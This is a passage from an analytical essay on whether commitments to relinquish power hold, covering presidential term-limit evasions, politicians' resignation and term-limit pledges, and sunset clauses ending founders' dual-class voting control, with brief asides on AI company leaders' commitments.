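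In Niger, President Mamadou Tandja ignored such a ruling. In 2009 the constitutional court found that he could not hold a referendum to extend his stay, because the constitution made the term limit unamendable. The judges had read the law correctly, but they had no way to make him leave. Tandja dissolved the court, appointed new judges and held the referendum anyway. West African governments suspended Niger from their regional bloc, and the United States and the European Union froze aid. Soldiers deposed him eight days before the Colombian ruling.

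Elsewhere, courts have more often helped presidents stay. They played some part in 30 percent of the successful attempts that Versteeg and colleagues studied. Some judges had reason to be afraid. The vice-president of Burundi's constitutional court fled the country, citing death threats, shortly before the court cleared Pierre Nkurunziza for a third term in 2015. Others owed their posts to the president's allies. In Bolivia, voters elect the constitutional judges, but only from candidates approved by two-thirds of the legislature, which Morales's party dominated. In 2017 these judges removed his term limit altogether, a year after voters refused to do so in a referendum.

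In 2009 Honduras's Congress, courts and army together removed President Manuel Zelaya because they suspected him of planning to escape the country's single-term limit. Six years later the Supreme Court struck down that limit, relying mainly on international human rights law.

A president who controls the courts is more likely to take his case to them, while one who faces independent judges may try another method or give up. The five successes in six court attempts are therefore weak evidence of how a typical court would rule. They do suggest that a court is poorly suited to decide whether the trigger has been met when the promiser can choose whether to go before it.

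### Two studies that nearly agree

Ginsburg and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from a longer record. A 2010 draft of their study covers 352 leaders since 1875 who served until their term limit. Of these, 89 tried to stay in office and 71 succeeded. The draft calls term limits "surprisingly effective", at least in democracies.

The two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Versteeg and colleagues counted attempts made through court rulings or through successors the president controlled, which the earlier data could not fully capture. Without those 12 attempts, seven of which succeeded, the two studies' results are very close.

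| | Ginsburg and colleagues, 2010 draft | Versteeg and colleagues | Versteeg and colleagues, without courts and successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1875–2006 | 2000–2018 | 2000–2018 |
| Reached the limit | 352 | About 180 (implied) | About 180 (implied) |
| Tried to stay | 89 (25%) | 60 (33%) | 48 (27%) |
| Succeeded | 71 (20%) | 40 (22%) | 33 (18%) |

In both studies, roughly one in five presidents who reach a term limit stay in office beyond it. The figures match partly by chance, since the studies cover different periods and the later study's denominator is an estimate. Versteeg and colleagues also searched harder for failed attempts, which raises the share of presidents who tried to stay but not the share who succeeded.

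The main disagreement is over amendments. Ginsburg and colleagues treat a term limit as a default rule that a president can overcome with enough political support, and they regard the 29 leaders who stayed by amending the constitution as fairly unproblematic. They count only the other 42 cases, 12 percent of leaders who reached their limit, as serious breaks with the constitutional order. Versteeg and colleagues count a successful amendment as evasion.

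Each view fits some cases. A term limit is a promise to the public, and people can normally release someone from a promise made to them. If Colombians had freely voted to give Uribe another term, it would be odd to say he had cheated them. But the release means much less when the president controls the press and the courts, as many presidents who amend their constitutions do. Ginsburg and colleagues are more careful on this point in the published version of the earlier study than in the draft. In the published abstract, they say that leaders observe term limits with remarkable frequency "in consolidated democracies", a qualification missing from the draft's abstract.

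The draft put a leader's predicted chance of overstaying at 10 percent, with everything else at its average. The chance was 13 percentage points higher for former soldiers and 26 points higher for leaders who had come to power irregularly, for example by a coup. Democracy and an older constitution both lowered it. Leaders allowed two or more terms were also much more likely to overstay than those allowed one, perhaps because a second term gives them time to gather the power they need. This pattern fits the argument that promises weaken as the promiser grows stronger, but it appeared only among autocracies.

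Neither study shows how many presidents left because of the limit. Some would have left anyway, because they respected custom or wanted to retire, and nobody has found a good way to tell them apart from the rest.

### Whether to let former presidents return

Some constitutions bar a president for life after one or two terms, while others require only a break before another term. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau 2020) argues for requiring only a break, because a would-be authoritarian is more likely to leave if he can hope to come back, and his absence gives other parties time to grow stronger. In the terms used earlier, the chance of a return raises E, the payoff from leaving, and a few years under someone else may restore q.

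Chile had the kind of alternation they hope for. Michelle Bachelet and Sebastián Piñera took turns as president from 2006 to 2022. Each served two separate terms and left on time after both. But the second benefit depends on an independent successor. Vladimir Putin took a four-year break from the Russian presidency without giving up much power, and his rivals did not grow stronger while he was away. Ortega, too, returned to office under a rule that allowed non-consecutive terms, and then had the rule removed.

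The statistical evidence does not strongly support either side. Ginsburg and colleagues found that banning a later return had no significant effect on whether leaders overstayed, but the estimate was imprecise, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The study also measured only whether leaders left on time, so a president who did so, returned four years later and then abolished the limit would count as having complied the first time.

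Requiring presidents to take a break from office seems better than banning them for life where parties and courts can use that time. Where they can't, a lifetime ban seems better, but unfortunately those are also the countries where a president is most likely to defeat one.

Other designs try to protect the term limit from amendment. A high voting threshold helps only if the president's party falls short of it. A two-thirds threshold narrowly stopped Muluzi, but Kagame easily met one of three-quarters. A constitution can declare the limit unamendable, as Niger's did, but a president may then try to replace the whole constitution. Ginsburg and colleagues mention a cleverer rule from Bolivia's 1880 constitution, under which a change to the presidential term applied only to future presidents. An incumbent who can't benefit from an amendment has much less reason to push for one. He might still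 try to remove this rule first, so it needs at least as much protection as the limit.

### The American custom

The United States had no written limit on presidential terms for most of its history. Until late in the Philadelphia convention of 1787, the delegates planned to give the president a single seven-year term, but the final text allowed unlimited re-election. Thomas Jefferson considered the lack of a limit one of the constitution's defects.

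George Washington left after two terms in 1797, and Jefferson later did the same. Andrew Jackson favoured a one-term limit, according to an essay from Colorado College, but served two terms before retiring, as had become the tradition. By 1839 John Quincy Adams was calling the tradition a "tacit subsidiary constitutional law". No court could enforce it, so parties and voters had to. Ulysses Grant sought a third term in 1880, a little over three years after leaving office, and the Republican convention chose James Garfield instead.

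The custom lasted until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940, with Europe at war. Its long survival is limited evidence of its strength, since many presidents lost office, died or were too unpopular to test it. Jefferson and Jackson are better evidence, because either could easily have won again, according to Ginsburg and colleagues. The custom had no formal procedure for changing it, so Roosevelt only needed voters to accept an exception, which they did in 1940 and again in 1944.

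Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, cited the American two-term custom when he declined to run in 1938 and handed the presidency to his deputy. After Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom, Trujillo took the office back.

Congress proposed the Twenty-Second Amendment in 1947 and the states ratified it in 1951. It bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, though it exempted Harry Truman, who was then in office. Changing it would require the approval of three-quarters of the states, so a president with ordinary levels of support could not realistically stay in office by amending it.

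Reinterpretation is a little easier to imagine. The Twenty-second Amendment restricts only election to the presidency, and the legal scholar Akhil Amar has suggested that a president could in theory hold power for up to 16 years by alternating with the vice-president. Others reply that the Twelfth Amendment bars anyone ineligible to be president from becoming vice-president. The question became less theoretical when Donald Trump said he was open to a third term and his company sold "Trump 2028" merchandise, as Mulholland recounts in a law review article on such loopholes.

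### Newer cases, to late 2026

Nayib Bukele of El Salvador removed the obstacles to his re-election one at a time. The constitution barred consecutive terms. In May 2021 his majority in the Legislative Assembly replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber, and that September the new judges ruled that he could run again. He won easily in 2024. Constitutional amendments still needed the approval of two successive legislatures, with an election in between. The Assembly used that procedure to abolish the requirement, completing the change in January 2025. Six months later it approved indefinite re-election and longer terms in a single day, by 57 votes to 3.

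Senegal's term limit held. A constitutional reform in 2016 had shortened the presidential term, and supporters of Macky Sall argued that this restarted his count, much as Wade had argued before him. After deadly protests in June 2023, Sall announced that he would not run. When he later postponed the 2024 election, the Constitutional Council ruled against him, becoming one of the few courts to block an extension. The judges were probably freer to do so than in 2012, because Sall had already given up a third term and had less than seven weeks left in office.

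Zimbabwe's term limit, which Mugabe had not wanted, required Emmerson Mnangagwa to leave in 2028. On 7 July 2026 he signed an amendment that lengthens terms from five years to seven, moves the next election to 2030 and has parliament, instead of voters, choose the president, according to a Human Rights Watch report carried in allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term* (2026). Mnangagwa gained two years even though the 2013 constitution had a rule, much like Bolivia's old one, that extending a term limit could not benefit anyone who already held the office. The amendment also lengthened the terms of the members of parliament who approved it (allAfrica's *Zimbabwe*, 2026), and people who gain from an extension are unlikely to enforce a limit against someone else.

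Cameroon abolished its term limit in 2008, and a more recent change allows an appointed vice-president to take over without an election. CIVICUS's *Autocracy by legal means* (2026) argues that leaders who work through courts and parliaments escape the international penalties that follow coups. Niger did face sanctions in 2009, but by then President Tandja had dissolved its parliament and highest court. A president who keeps these institutions and wins their consent is much harder to punish, which lowers L in the inequality as well as q.

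It is still unclear whether the presidential term limit will hold in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Standard's *Tshisekedi faces uncertain path to a third term* notes that the constitution limits the president to two terms and forbids any amendment of that limit. In November 2026, two years before the next election is due, Félix Tshisekedi signed a law that makes constitutional referendums easier to hold. He has said he would accept another term if the people wanted it, and allAfrica's *DR Congo President Clears Path for Possible Third Term* (2026) reports that the opposition suspects him of preparing for one. A new constitution would be the obvious way to get around the ban on amendment. His predecessor Joseph Kabila, who stayed past his own limit in 2016 by delaying an election, now has links to a rebel movement and has threatened to end what he calls tyranny, by force if necessary.

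## Personal pledges to resign

Some promises to leave office are backed only by the promiser's word, and he can take them back, as Wade did in Senegal. This may anger voters, colleagues or customers, but sometimes their anger does him very little harm.

Personal pledges to resign differ most in what triggers them. Some leaders promise to resign if they lose a public vote, and others promise to leave after a set time. A few say they will leave once some condition is met, and decide for themselves when that has happened.

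### Staking the job on a vote

In April 1969 Charles de Gaulle, president of France for ten years, put a reform of the Senate and the regions to a referendum. He vowed to resign "without delay" if he lost, according to EBSCO's *De Gaulle Steps Down*. On 27 April 53 percent of voters voted no, and his resignation took effect at noon the next day. By three that afternoon the president of the Senate had moved into the Élysée Palace as interim head of state. The constitution did not require de Gaulle to resign, and he had more than three years of his term left. He and his supporters had warned at every election that chaos would follow a defeat, but the handover was calm.

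Matteo Renzi, Italy's prime minister, made a similar pledge over a referendum on constitutional reform in December 2016. Rampen (2016) reported in *Italian PM Matteo Renzi resigns after referendum No vote* that 60 percent voted No, on a turnout of nearly 70 percent. In a speech that night, quoted by the Robert Schuman Foundation, Renzi announced that his time as head of government was over, and he left the post within days.

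He had also said that if he lost, he would consider his political career a failure and leave politics altogether, though he later tried to soften these statements. After the defeat he stayed on as leader of the Democratic Party. He resigned from that job in February 2017, won it back in a party ballot that spring and led the party into the 2018 general election. Unlike resigning as prime minister, leaving politics had no obvious date or test, and plenty of people in his party wanted him back.

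Ceccarini and Bordignon (2017) conclude in *Referendum on Renzi* that the referendum turned into a vote on Renzi himself. A leader's pledge to resign if a proposal is defeated gives people who dislike the leader a reason to vote against a proposal they might otherwise support, so it can make defeat more likely.

Both men left promptly, but a defeat of this kind can end a leader's career without any pledge. David Cameron told British voters in 2016 that he would stay on as prime minister whatever they decided about the European Union, but announced his resignation the morning after they voted to leave. Renzi in particular might have had to resign even without his pledge, because parliament could have removed him. The pledge may have mattered less than its timing, because it fell due when the leader had just lost a national vote and was in a poor position to resist.

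### Promising to serve three terms

Politicians who pledge to serve a fixed number of terms are usually at their most powerful when they are due to leave. American politicians made such pledges in the 1990s. Term limits for Congress were popular, but in 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not impose them, and Congress failed to pass a constitutional amendment. Campaigners, led by the group U.S. Term Limits, then asked candidates to limit themselves, preferably to three two-year terms in the House of Representatives.

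Candidates had good reason to make these pledges. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours term limits, cites a poll in which 72 percent of respondents preferred a candidate who pledged to serve no more than three House terms to one who "refuses to self limit". That wording is slanted towards the pledge, but the advantage was probably real. *The Politics of Self-Imposed Term Limits* uses a formal model to show that such pledges can emerge in equilibrium, although the model's two candidates can commit during the campaign not to seek re-election, while real candidates could only promise not to.

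George Nethercutt, a Republican lawyer from Spokane, Washington, campaigned on term limits in 1994 against Thomas Foley, the Speaker of the House, who had served 15 terms. Nethercutt promised to leave after three. Term-limits groups put more than $300,000 into his campaign, according to WORLD's *Breaking the term limit*, and he became the first challenger in over a century to unseat a Speaker.

In 1999 he announced that he would run for a fourth term. By then he sat on the House committee that allocates federal spending, and he gave that as one reason to stay. He also told WORLD that he had work to finish on farming and electricity, that his party could not risk another open seat, and that in 1994 he had not realised how complicated Washington was. He said he had prayed about it and had not heard that he should do something else.

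His former backers tried to punish him. By his own estimate, they had spent at least $600,000 against him by September 2000, about twice what they had spent to elect him. They put up a billboard in Spokane thanking him for keeping his word, and had someone in a weasel costume follow him around picnics and parades until his staff began hiding his schedule. That spring he polled at only 40 percent against unknown challengers. But he beat a pro-term-limits radio host in the primary, won the general election easily and won again in 2002, as HistoryLink records. He gave up the seat in 2004 and ran unsuccessfully for the Senate.

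The Congressional Research Service's *Term Limits for Members of Congress* (2000) found that 59 sitting members had promised to limit their service, and that ten of them reached their limit in 2000. Seven kept their promise. Nethercutt and two others, whom CBS News named as Scott McInnis of Colorado and Martin Meehan of Massachusetts, broke theirs and won re-election.

This count seems to leave out J. C. Watts of Oklahoma. The Los Angeles Times' *Incumbents Balk at Self-Imposed Checkout Times* listed him among the members whose self-imposed three-term limits expired in 2000, but he won a fourth term that November. With Watts included, seven of 11 kept their promise. The law review article *Congressional Term Limits* (2012) says nearly all the Republicans reneged, which cannot be right for 2000.

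PR Watch's *Remember Those Term-Limit Pledges?* found that all ten members of Congress who had pledged to leave in 2006 were running again. Seven had promised in 1994 to leave after 12 years, which gave them longer to gain seniority than most members whose pledges came due earlier. But the other three had promised to serve only six years, so the length of the pledge can't fully explain why all ten ran again.

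A more likely explanation is that other members had seen Nethercutt win despite breaking his pledge. Term-limits groups had planned to spend $20 million around the 2000 elections but failed to unseat any of the three pledge-breakers. In 2005, Roll Call's *Promises to Keep* complained that members broke their pledges "with impunity" and with little news coverage. Mike McIntyre of North Carolina, who had promised to stop after 12 years, ran again in 2008 and won by 38 percentage points, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Power and promises*.

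### Why voters let it pass

The members who wavered before 2000 told the Los Angeles Times that they had gained influence and could now bring more federal money home. Matt Salmon of Arizona, who kept his pledge, said that the longer a member stays, the easier it is to raise money and the better the committee posts and pension become. The theory predicts this rise in B, the gain from staying. Voters were supposed to enforce the promise, but they also stood to gain if a member broke it, because a senior member can do more for a district than a new one. Republican leaders stood to gain too, and lobbied members to stay so that the party would have fewer open seats to defend.

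McInnis also argued that once the Supreme Court had freed other members to stay, leaving would only put his own district at a disadvantage, for example in disputes with California over water. Anthropic reasoned in much the same way when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. McInnis had a point, and his voters gave him 68 percent of the vote in 1998, after he had said he would stay. But seven colleagues faced the same disadvantage and left, including Tillie Fowler of Florida, who had just joined the party leadership and had openly wondered whether to go.

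Glover (2026), a political scientist at the University of Maine, summarises research on broken promises in general. Voters can easily judge a narrow promise such as a two-term pledge, and breaking one lowers their trust in the politician. But it usually has little effect on their overall approval of the politician, especially among supporters of the same party. It also hurts newcomers far more than established incumbents, which is a problem for pledges to limit time in office, because only incumbents can break them.

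Glover's example is Susan Collins, who won a Senate seat in Maine in 1996 after promising to serve two terms, and went on to win five. She lost her bid for a sixth in November 2026. Shepherd (2026), in *‘This is it’*, attributes the defeat to a wave of opposition to President Trump, who had lost Maine by about 7 points in 2024 (Stanton, 2026, *Troy Jackson beats Susan Collins, ousting Maine GOP veteran*). Voters had already re-elected Collins three times despite the broken pledge, so it is unlikely to have decided the 2026 election.

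### Waiting for a successor

On 5 March 2020, President Alassane Ouattara of Ivory Coast solemnly announced to parliament that he would not run in that October's election. He said he would hand power to a younger generation, according to *Ivory Coast president rules out running for third term*. The law may not have required him to step down. In *A Risky Third Term Bid in Côte d’Ivoire*, Gavin thought that a third term might fit the letter of the constitution, if the new text adopted in 2016 had restarted the count of his terms, but surely not its intent.

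Ouattara's party nominated the prime minister, Amadou Gon Coulibaly, who died on 8 July. On 6 August Ouattara announced that he would run after all. The Institute for Security Studies' *Côte d'Ivoire and the 'third-term' virus* reports that he called the death force majeure, a legal term for an event beyond anyone's control that excuses a broken contract. He admitted he had promised not to run and described running as "a real sacrifice", China Daily (2020) reported.

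The death was unexpected, but Ouattara's pledge in March had not depended on who would replace him, and his party still had 16 weeks to find another candidate. In effect, he added that condition later and decided for himself whether it was met. He won that October while his main opponents boycotted the vote, and won a fourth term in 2025. An emergency could justify one extra term, but by 2025 he had had five years to find another successor.

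Elon Musk also added a condition late. He bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022, and on 18 December he asked its users whether he should step down as its head, promising to abide by the result. Like de Gaulle's pledge, this one had a deadline and a public count. *Twitter votes for Musk to step down as CEO* (Gordon, 2022) reports that 57.5 percent of the 17.5 million votes were for him to go. Musk then said that he would resign as soon as he found "someone foolish enough to take the job", a condition only he could judge, and that he would run the software and servers teams after that, according to DW's *Elon Musk says he will step down as Twitter CEO* (2022).

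Musk announced in May 2023 that he had hired Linda Yaccarino as chief executive. She started on 5 June, five and a half months after the poll closed, which is not an unreasonable time to fill the job. But Musk still owned the company, as Graphic Online's *Elon Musk* had pointed out he would, and he became executive chairman and chief technology officer. He was no longer chief executive, but he could still choose who was. Twitter's users could complain or leave but had no say in running the company. Its advertisers had more influence, and Yaccarino had previously run advertising sales at NBCUniversal.

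### Heads of AI companies

No head of a leading AI company appears to have publicly promised to resign on a stated condition, although a remark in an interview could easily have been missed. Musk comes closest, since he founded the AI company xAI in 2023, but his promise concerned Twitter. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development in September 2026, but a lab can slow down, or fail to, without changing its chief executive. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's board could fire him, which describes the board's power rather than a promise to resign. Researchers who pledge to walk out together would leave their chief executive in place.

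A chief executive could easily write such a pledge, promising to resign if a named outside evaluator found that the company had released a model in breach of its own safety policy. The evaluator, rather than the chief executive, would judge whether the condition had been met. But the pledge might not apply until after years of growth, when investors and staff would have much more to lose from a change of chief executive. In that respect it would be closer to Nethercutt's promise than to de Gaulle's.

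### When a bare pledge holds

| Promiser | What made the pledge fall due | Time from pledge to due date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Gaulle | Losing a referendum | Weeks | Left the next day |
| Renzi | Losing a referendum | About a year | Left the premiership within days, stayed in politics |
| Members of Congress due in 2000 | Three or four terms, in most cases | Mostly six to eight years | 7 of 10 left, or 7 of 11 with Watts |
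| Members of Congress due in 2006 | Six or 12 years in office | Six or 12 years | None of 10 left |
| Ouattara | The 2020 election | Eight months | Withdrew the pledge after five months and won |
| Musk | An online poll | Less than a day | Left as chief executive after five and a half months, kept ownership |

A bare pledge seems most likely to hold when it has a public trigger, a near date, and an audience willing and able to punish the promiser for breaking it. A public trigger lets people tell when the promiser is late, and a near date leaves less time to gain power or think of reasons to stay. The audience probably matters most. Ouattara had a public trigger and a near date but lacked such an audience, and he broke his pledge. His own party was asking him to run, and his opponents could not stop him. De Gaulle and Renzi, by contrast, had just learned that most voters were against them.

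The evidence for this is thin. De Gaulle, Renzi, Ouattara and Musk are well known partly because their pledges ended dramatically, and four hand-picked cases cannot separate the effects of three conditions that often occur together. The congressional counts are better because they cover everyone whose pledge came due in a given year, but only if the list of pledges is complete, and the omission of Watts suggests that it is not quite complete.

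The seven members who left Congress in 2000 also do not fit the pattern well. Their pledges were six or eight years old, and McInnis had already shown that voters would forgive a breach. Some may have feared the advertising campaign or wanted to run for another office later. Mark Sanford of South Carolina, who was one of the seven and became governor two years later, said he kept his pledge because representative government rests on trust and politicians damage that trust when they break their word.

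## Clauses that end a founder's voting control

A founder's sunset clause is part of the company's charter, so investors don't have to rely only on the founder's promise. Founders usually accept one just before an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, when they have the most reason to reassure investors.

### What ten votes a share are worth

In a typical dual-class company, the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one. A founder who owns a fraction s of the company holds this fraction of the votes:

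10s / (10s + 1 − s)

If a founder's shares carry 10 votes each and all other shares carry one, a 10 percent stake gives the founder 52.6 percent of the votes. The founder can keep selling shares, which normally convert to one-vote shares when sold, and still have a majority until the stake falls to one eleventh of the company, about 9.1 percent. With 20 votes a share, the founder would keep a majority until the stake fell to about 4.8 percent.

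The largest example so far is SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Elon Musk has about 42 percent of the economic rights and more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026).

A time-based sunset clause converts high-vote shares into ordinary ones on a fixed date. An ownership-based clause converts them when the founder's stake falls below some fraction of the company. Other clauses take effect when the founder dies, becomes unable to work or leaves.

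| Clause | Founder's stake at that point | Votes just before | Votes just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 10% | 52.6% | 10% |
| Stake falls below 5 percent | Just under 5% | About 34% | Just under 5% |
| Death, incapacity or departure | 10% | 52.6% | 10%, held by the founder or the heirs |

With ten-vote shares, the 5 percent clause takes effect long after the founder has lost the majority. It still matters because many small shareholders don't vote. At 5 percent of the shares, a founder has 34.5 percent of all votes and wins any ballot in which the other shareholders cast fewer than about 53 percent of theirs. A 10 percent threshold would take effect while the founder still had a majority. No such threshold would work if a charter fixed the founders' share of the votes outright, as Anthropic has proposed to do with a single founder share.

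The clauses also differ in how much room they leave for argument. Anyone can check a date, and counting shares is nearly as easy. It is harder to say whether a founder has left if she stops being chief executive but becomes chair of the board, so the clause's wording matters a great deal.

### How many companies have a clause

Using an IPO database kept by the finance professor Jay Ritter, Adams and Ferreira found that the share of US companies that listed with unequal votes rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025, excluding shell companies and some tax-driven structures. The August 2026 revision of Kim, Levit and Michaely's 2019 working paper, *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, puts the 2025 figure above 40 percent, probably because they counted a different set of companies. Dual-class IPOs have been the majority of technology IPOs since 2020 and made up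 close to 95 percent of them by value in 2025.

*Dual Class* (Jenkins 2025) cites a count by the research firm Minerva Analytics of 259 US companies with dual-class shares. Almost four-fifths had at least one sunset clause, and 120 had a dilution-based one, which takes effect when the high-vote shares become a small enough part of the total.

Large investors mostly want an early fixed date. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other big shareholders, recommends that the extra votes end within seven years of the IPO. Only six of the 259 companies had such a clause. Another 28 had dates between eight and 50 years after listing. That makes 34 companies with a time-based clause, although Minerva gives the total as 24.

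Shareholder proposals to abolish dual-class share structures altogether consistently fail, according to Minerva Analytics' *Minerva DCSS Briefing Selected Highlights* (2025). A founder with a majority of the votes can vote them down.

### Should a founder's control expire?

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known case for having a founder's voting control expire in 2017. Fisch and Solomon summarise their argument in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) before criticising it. A founder may understand a young company better than anyone who could replace her, but that advantage tends to fade as the company and its markets change. Meanwhile, her conflict of interest grows as she sells shares but keeps control of the vote. With 40 percent of the equity she bears 40 cents of every dollar the company wastes, but only 10 cents once she has sold down to 10 percent.

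Such a founder has little reason to give up control voluntarily. Suppose that ending it would raise the company's value by $1 billion, and her 10 percent stake by $100 million. If control is worth $150 million to her in pay, perks and status, she will keep it, and the other shareholders will miss out on $900 million. In the earlier inequality, B is 150 and E is 100, so she will give up control only if the penalty or her reputation is worth at least another 50.

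Kim and colleagues defend founder control by arguing that shareholders cannot bind themselves in advance to keep a founder. A founder may spend years on work that is valuable only inside her own company. Once she has finished, shareholders may gain by replacing her. If she expects this, she will put in less effort from the start. Extra votes protect her from being replaced, so she works harder.

The same model contains the case against her. After t years, the founder diverts a fraction of the company's cash flow equal to

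φ(1 − exp(−τt))

where φ is the most she could ever take and τ measures how quickly she becomes entrenched. If φ is 20 percent and τ is 0.1, she takes about 8 percent in year five, 13 percent in year ten and 17 percent in year 20. The dual-class company is worth more than its single-class equivalent at first, because the founder worked harder, and may be worth less later on. A sunset clause would stop the diversion, but a founder who saw it coming would also have less to work for.

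Fisch and Solomon object mainly to fixed dates, which they consider arbitrary. Existing clauses ran from three years to 20, and their length had no obvious connection to the business. When the software company Workday listed in 2012 with a 20-year clause, its founders were 71 and 46, so they would be 91 and 66 when it took effect. Even a seven-year clause gives a bad founder time to do a lot of damage, while a 15-year clause may remove a good one who is still useful. A known end date also encourages a founder to profit from control while she has it, for instance by steering opportunities to another company she owns.

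They would rather tie expiry to events, such as the founder's death or departure or a large fall in her stake. These events are more closely related to the reasons for giving her control than a date is. But apart from death and illness, the founder mostly decides whether these events happen, so she can keep her votes by not selling or leaving.

### What company values suggest

Economists usually test these arguments with Tobin's q, the market value of a company divided by the value of its assets. A higher q means investors expect the company to earn more from its assets.

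Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched 563 dual-class companies that listed in the United States between 1980 and 2019 with similar single-class ones. Adams and Ferreira summarise the results. At the end of the IPO year, average q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the single-class ones, a premium of about 14 percent. With statistical controls, the premium lasted through the sixth year and became a discount of about 0.2 from the seventh. At the IPO, only companies run by founders younger than 49 had a premium, which was about 0.7.

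The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' votes and their equity had widened. This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument well, and the timing fits a seven-year clause. Selection could explain part of the early premium, because founders of companies that investors badly want to own can get both a high price and extra votes.

Kim and colleagues tried to get around this problem by studying companies that changed their share structure after listing, 186 that adopted dual-class shares and 224 that abolished them. In the year of adoption, q rose by 0.21 compared with companies that kept a single class. That gain had essentially disappeared ten years later, but the increase in patents (weighted by later citations) lasted. Adopters had been on similar paths to the other companies beforehand, which makes a causal effect more believable. Still, a founder may have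 chosen the moment because she knew something investors didn't.

They also found that abolishing dual-class shares lowered q for a time at companies without a sunset clause, but had no visible effect at companies with one. They suggest that the clause had already weakened the founder's incentives, leaving less for abolition to weaken. A simpler possibility is that investors knew the extra votes would end and had already allowed for it in the share price.

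*Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation* (Lel, Netter and colleagues, 2025) examines how the whole stock market reacted to regulatory changes. Risk-adjusted returns rose when dual-class shares became less likely and fell when they became more likely. So investors seem to dislike dual-class shares on average, even if they will pay extra for particular young companies that have them.

Of these studies of company value, only Liang, Park and Zhang's *Riding off into the Sunset* (2022) compares the different kinds of sunset clause. It examined 2,061 listed US companies between 1996 and 2019. Dual-class companies with a sunset clause had higher market values after their IPOs than either single-class companies or dual-class companies without one. The result was strongest for clauses that end the extra votes when the founder dies, becomes incapacitated or leaves. That would make sense if a founder's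 control is valuable because of personal knowledge that her heirs may lack.

Better companies might be more willing to accept a clause. To account for this, Liang and colleagues relied on Silicon Valley law firms being more likely to write sunset clauses, and assumed that founders don't choose their lawyers for that reason. In this test, all three kinds of clause they examined, including time-based ones, were associated with higher company value, so the special advantage of departure clauses is less certain. The results would also be misleading if Silicon Valley lawyers attract more promising companies.

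### Losing the job and keeping the votes

When the ride-hailing company Lyft listed in 2019, its two founders received shares with 20 votes each. The Council of Institutional Investors warned that they would govern "as supreme monarchs in perpetuity". Four years later the founder who was chief executive handed the job to an outsider and became chair of the board.

Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, matched 79 venture-backed dual-class companies that went public between 2002 and 2020 with similar single-class companies. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after the IPO at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others.

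Takeovers account for the difference. Single-class companies were twice as likely to be bought, and a sale ends the chief executive's tenure. Apart from takeovers, chief executives resigned or lost their jobs at about the same rate in both groups. But a founder with enough votes can refuse to sell the company, so leaving out takeovers misses one way those votes protect her.

Poor results appeared to explain 66 percent of chief executive departures at dual-class companies and 59 percent at the others. The uncertainty range for that difference runs from 46 percentage points in one direction to 56 in the other. The study rules out the idea that dual-class chief executives are immune to bad results, but extra votes might still protect them considerably.

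Adams and Ferreira found a similar result on tenure in a study of 3,290 IPOs from 2000 to 2025, 466 of them dual-class. Over the first ten years after listing, a chief executive's expected tenure was 6.24 years at a dual-class company and 6.53 at a single-class one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap for founders was about seven weeks. Founders stayed 1.12 years longer than other chief executives, whatever the share structure.

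These findings weaken the claim that extra votes keep founders in the top job indefinitely, but they provide much less evidence about control. Aran and colleagues found that 31 chief executives who left dual-class companies without a sale still held 36 percent of the votes on average. Of the 31, 21 kept a role at the company, usually as chair, and four later returned as chief executive. A founder in this position has stepped down only in name, as Putin did when he left the presidency in 2008.

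Of the 79 companies, 37 had a time-based sunset clause, set to take effect an average of 9.6 years after the IPO. Only seven reached that date with the original chief executive in place, and 21 had already replaced theirs. Aran and colleagues conclude that such clauses have limited scope to affect who runs the company. They can still greatly affect who controls it, because the person losing votes may be a former chief executive who has kept a large block of them.

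### What happens as the end approaches

Some companies let the clause take effect. By 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors had recorded three whose extra votes ended on a fixed date: Groupon, MaxLinear and Texas Roadhouse. Yelp's ended in 2016, when its high-vote shares fell below a tenth of the total. Fisch and Solomon note that some analysts had expected buyers to come forward once founders lost control, but no one had bought any of these companies by 2019.

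*Extending Dual Class Stock* (Berger, Fisch and Solomon, 2023) describes how The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, changed a clause that would have ended its founder's voting control. The founder, Jeff Green, who was also chief executive, held 55 percent of the votes, mostly through Class B shares, which carried ten votes each. All Class B shares would convert to Class A once they made up less than 10 percent of the two classes combined. By March 2020 they were down to 11.2 percent, because Green had been selling shares and the company had been issuing new ones to its staff.

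The board appointed a committee to negotiate with Green. The committee and Green agreed to remove the 10 percent trigger and to end the extra votes after five years, or earlier if Green was removed as chief executive. Shareholders also received some other rights. The company adjourned the shareholder meeting for two weeks to seek more support, and on 22 December 2020 the holders of 52 percent of the shares not connected with Green approved the change.

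Green's own majority would have been enough to win an ordinary vote. The outside shareholders mattered because of how courts in Delaware, whose law governed the company, treated deals that benefit a controlling shareholder. If an independent committee and a majority of the unaffiliated shareholders both approved, judges would largely defer to them. Otherwise the company might have to prove in court that the deal was fair, which is very hard when nobody can put a price on several more years of control.

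A shareholder sued anyway and lost in 2022. The court accepted that the extension might have been a bad deal for the other shareholders, but held that its job was to check the process. Delaware weakened this protection in 2025 by passing a law under which approval by either the committee or the unaffiliated shareholders is enough for most such deals.

Berger and colleagues think that extensions will usually be difficult when outside shareholders can vote on them. Big investors such as Vanguard, Fidelity and the California public pension funds have policies against dual-class shares, and are unlikely to vote for an extension even when it would benefit the company, which the article treats as a bias. Fixed policies help anyone who wants the promise kept, because many separate investors have settled on the same position in advance and are harder to win over one by one. The Trade Desk vote shows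 that such policies do not always prevent an extension.

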